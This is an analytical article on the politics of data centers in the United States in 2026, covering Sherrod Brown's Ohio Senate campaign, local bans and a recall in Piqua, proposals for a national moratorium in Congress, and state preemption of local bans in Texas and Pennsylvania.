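Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centers central to his campaign for the US Senate in Ohio and called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, but his victory is only weak evidence that the issue can decide a major race.

Democrats won a landslide majority in the House and took control of the Senate on the same day, so Brown may have won mainly because it was a good year for his party. Husted had also tried to position himself against the industry by sponsoring a bill to make technology companies pay for the power generation and equipment their data centers need. The Senate blocked it, although Trump said he would have signed it, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Voters who cared about electricity bills could have had reason to support either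 candidate.

A better test would compare Brown's vote with that of other Ohio Democrats, both in places with a disputed data center and in similar places without one. If he did better relative to them where there was a dispute, the issue probably helped him. Evidence was also lacking a year earlier, when Democrats won in Virginia and Georgia. Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind.

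Rural votes are the hardest to interpret. Monroe and Sprigg townships in Ohio voted for zoning limits meant to preserve farmland, while Harwood refused to add a review. Piqua and Upper Sandusky, which adopted bans, are both in heavily Republican counties. A ballot measure lets a Republican there vote against data centers without voting for a Democrat. Republican politicians have also joined the opposition. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would support local moratoriums because people in his state were "on fire". Because both parties include critics of data centers, rural voters have little reason to switch parties over the issue.

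The evidence is much stronger for local officials. In Piqua, the mayor, the vice mayor and another commissioner lost their seats in a recall vote on the day the city banned data centers by two to one, according to The Highland County Press. The recall was over their approval of a Meta project a year earlier. A recall vote is about particular officials, so national politics can't easily explain the result. Council members considering a rezoning have more reason than senators to fear losing their seats over data centers.

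### Proposals for a national moratorium

A national moratorium had few supporters in Congress before the election, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in July in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*. Most members preferred to deal with electricity costs. The House voted overwhelmingly for a bill that would require state regulators to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a rule making data centers cover the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

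The November results encouraged moratorium supporters in both parties. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his colleagues to adopt a moratorium before they lost their majority in January. He had already sponsored a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require data centers to have their own power source. On November 17, several House Democrats and two members-elect called on Congress to pass the moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

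Under that bill, construction would stop until Congress enacts a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". New York's halt ends when officials finish a study, but this one could last many years because Congress would first have to agree on how to regulate AI. Supporters could see that condition as an advantage, because it would give technology companies a strong reason to want such a law. Local disputes over noise or water would not affect when building could resume.

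Economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real economic problem, but he called a nationwide halt "blunt and economically costly". He would make developers pay the extra costs they cause. He also said that a coalition demanding accountability is different from one prepared to stop construction. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a statewide moratorium with exceptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on NDAs.

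The bill's chances will improve only slightly in January. Jim McGovern, one of its original cosponsors, is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Trump, who condemned New York's much smaller halt, would almost certainly veto this one.

### Attempts to override local rules

The industry could try to get the state or federal government to override local bans, which lawyers call preemption. The House bill and Husted's bill both address electricity costs and would leave zoning to local governments, so the more immediate threat to a local ban comes from its own state.

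San Marcos became the first city in Texas to ban data centers when it removed them from the uses its zoning laws allow. Hallas (2026) reports in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* that state senator Paul Bettencourt promised in June to challenge the ban. Abbott's later statewide freeze made it harder to present San Marcos as an outlier.

Several states have overridden local limits on housing, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to do the same for data centers because the projects are so unpopular. A governor who forces towns to accept apartments can point to people who need homes, while the benefits of a data center mostly go to people elsewhere.

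Plymouth Township had to negotiate with Brian O'Neill partly because Pennsylvania law doesn't let it ban a lawful use of land. The state's House Bill 2533 would place a three-year moratorium on new data centers above 25 MW and let municipalities prohibit them. As of June, the bill had only been introduced.
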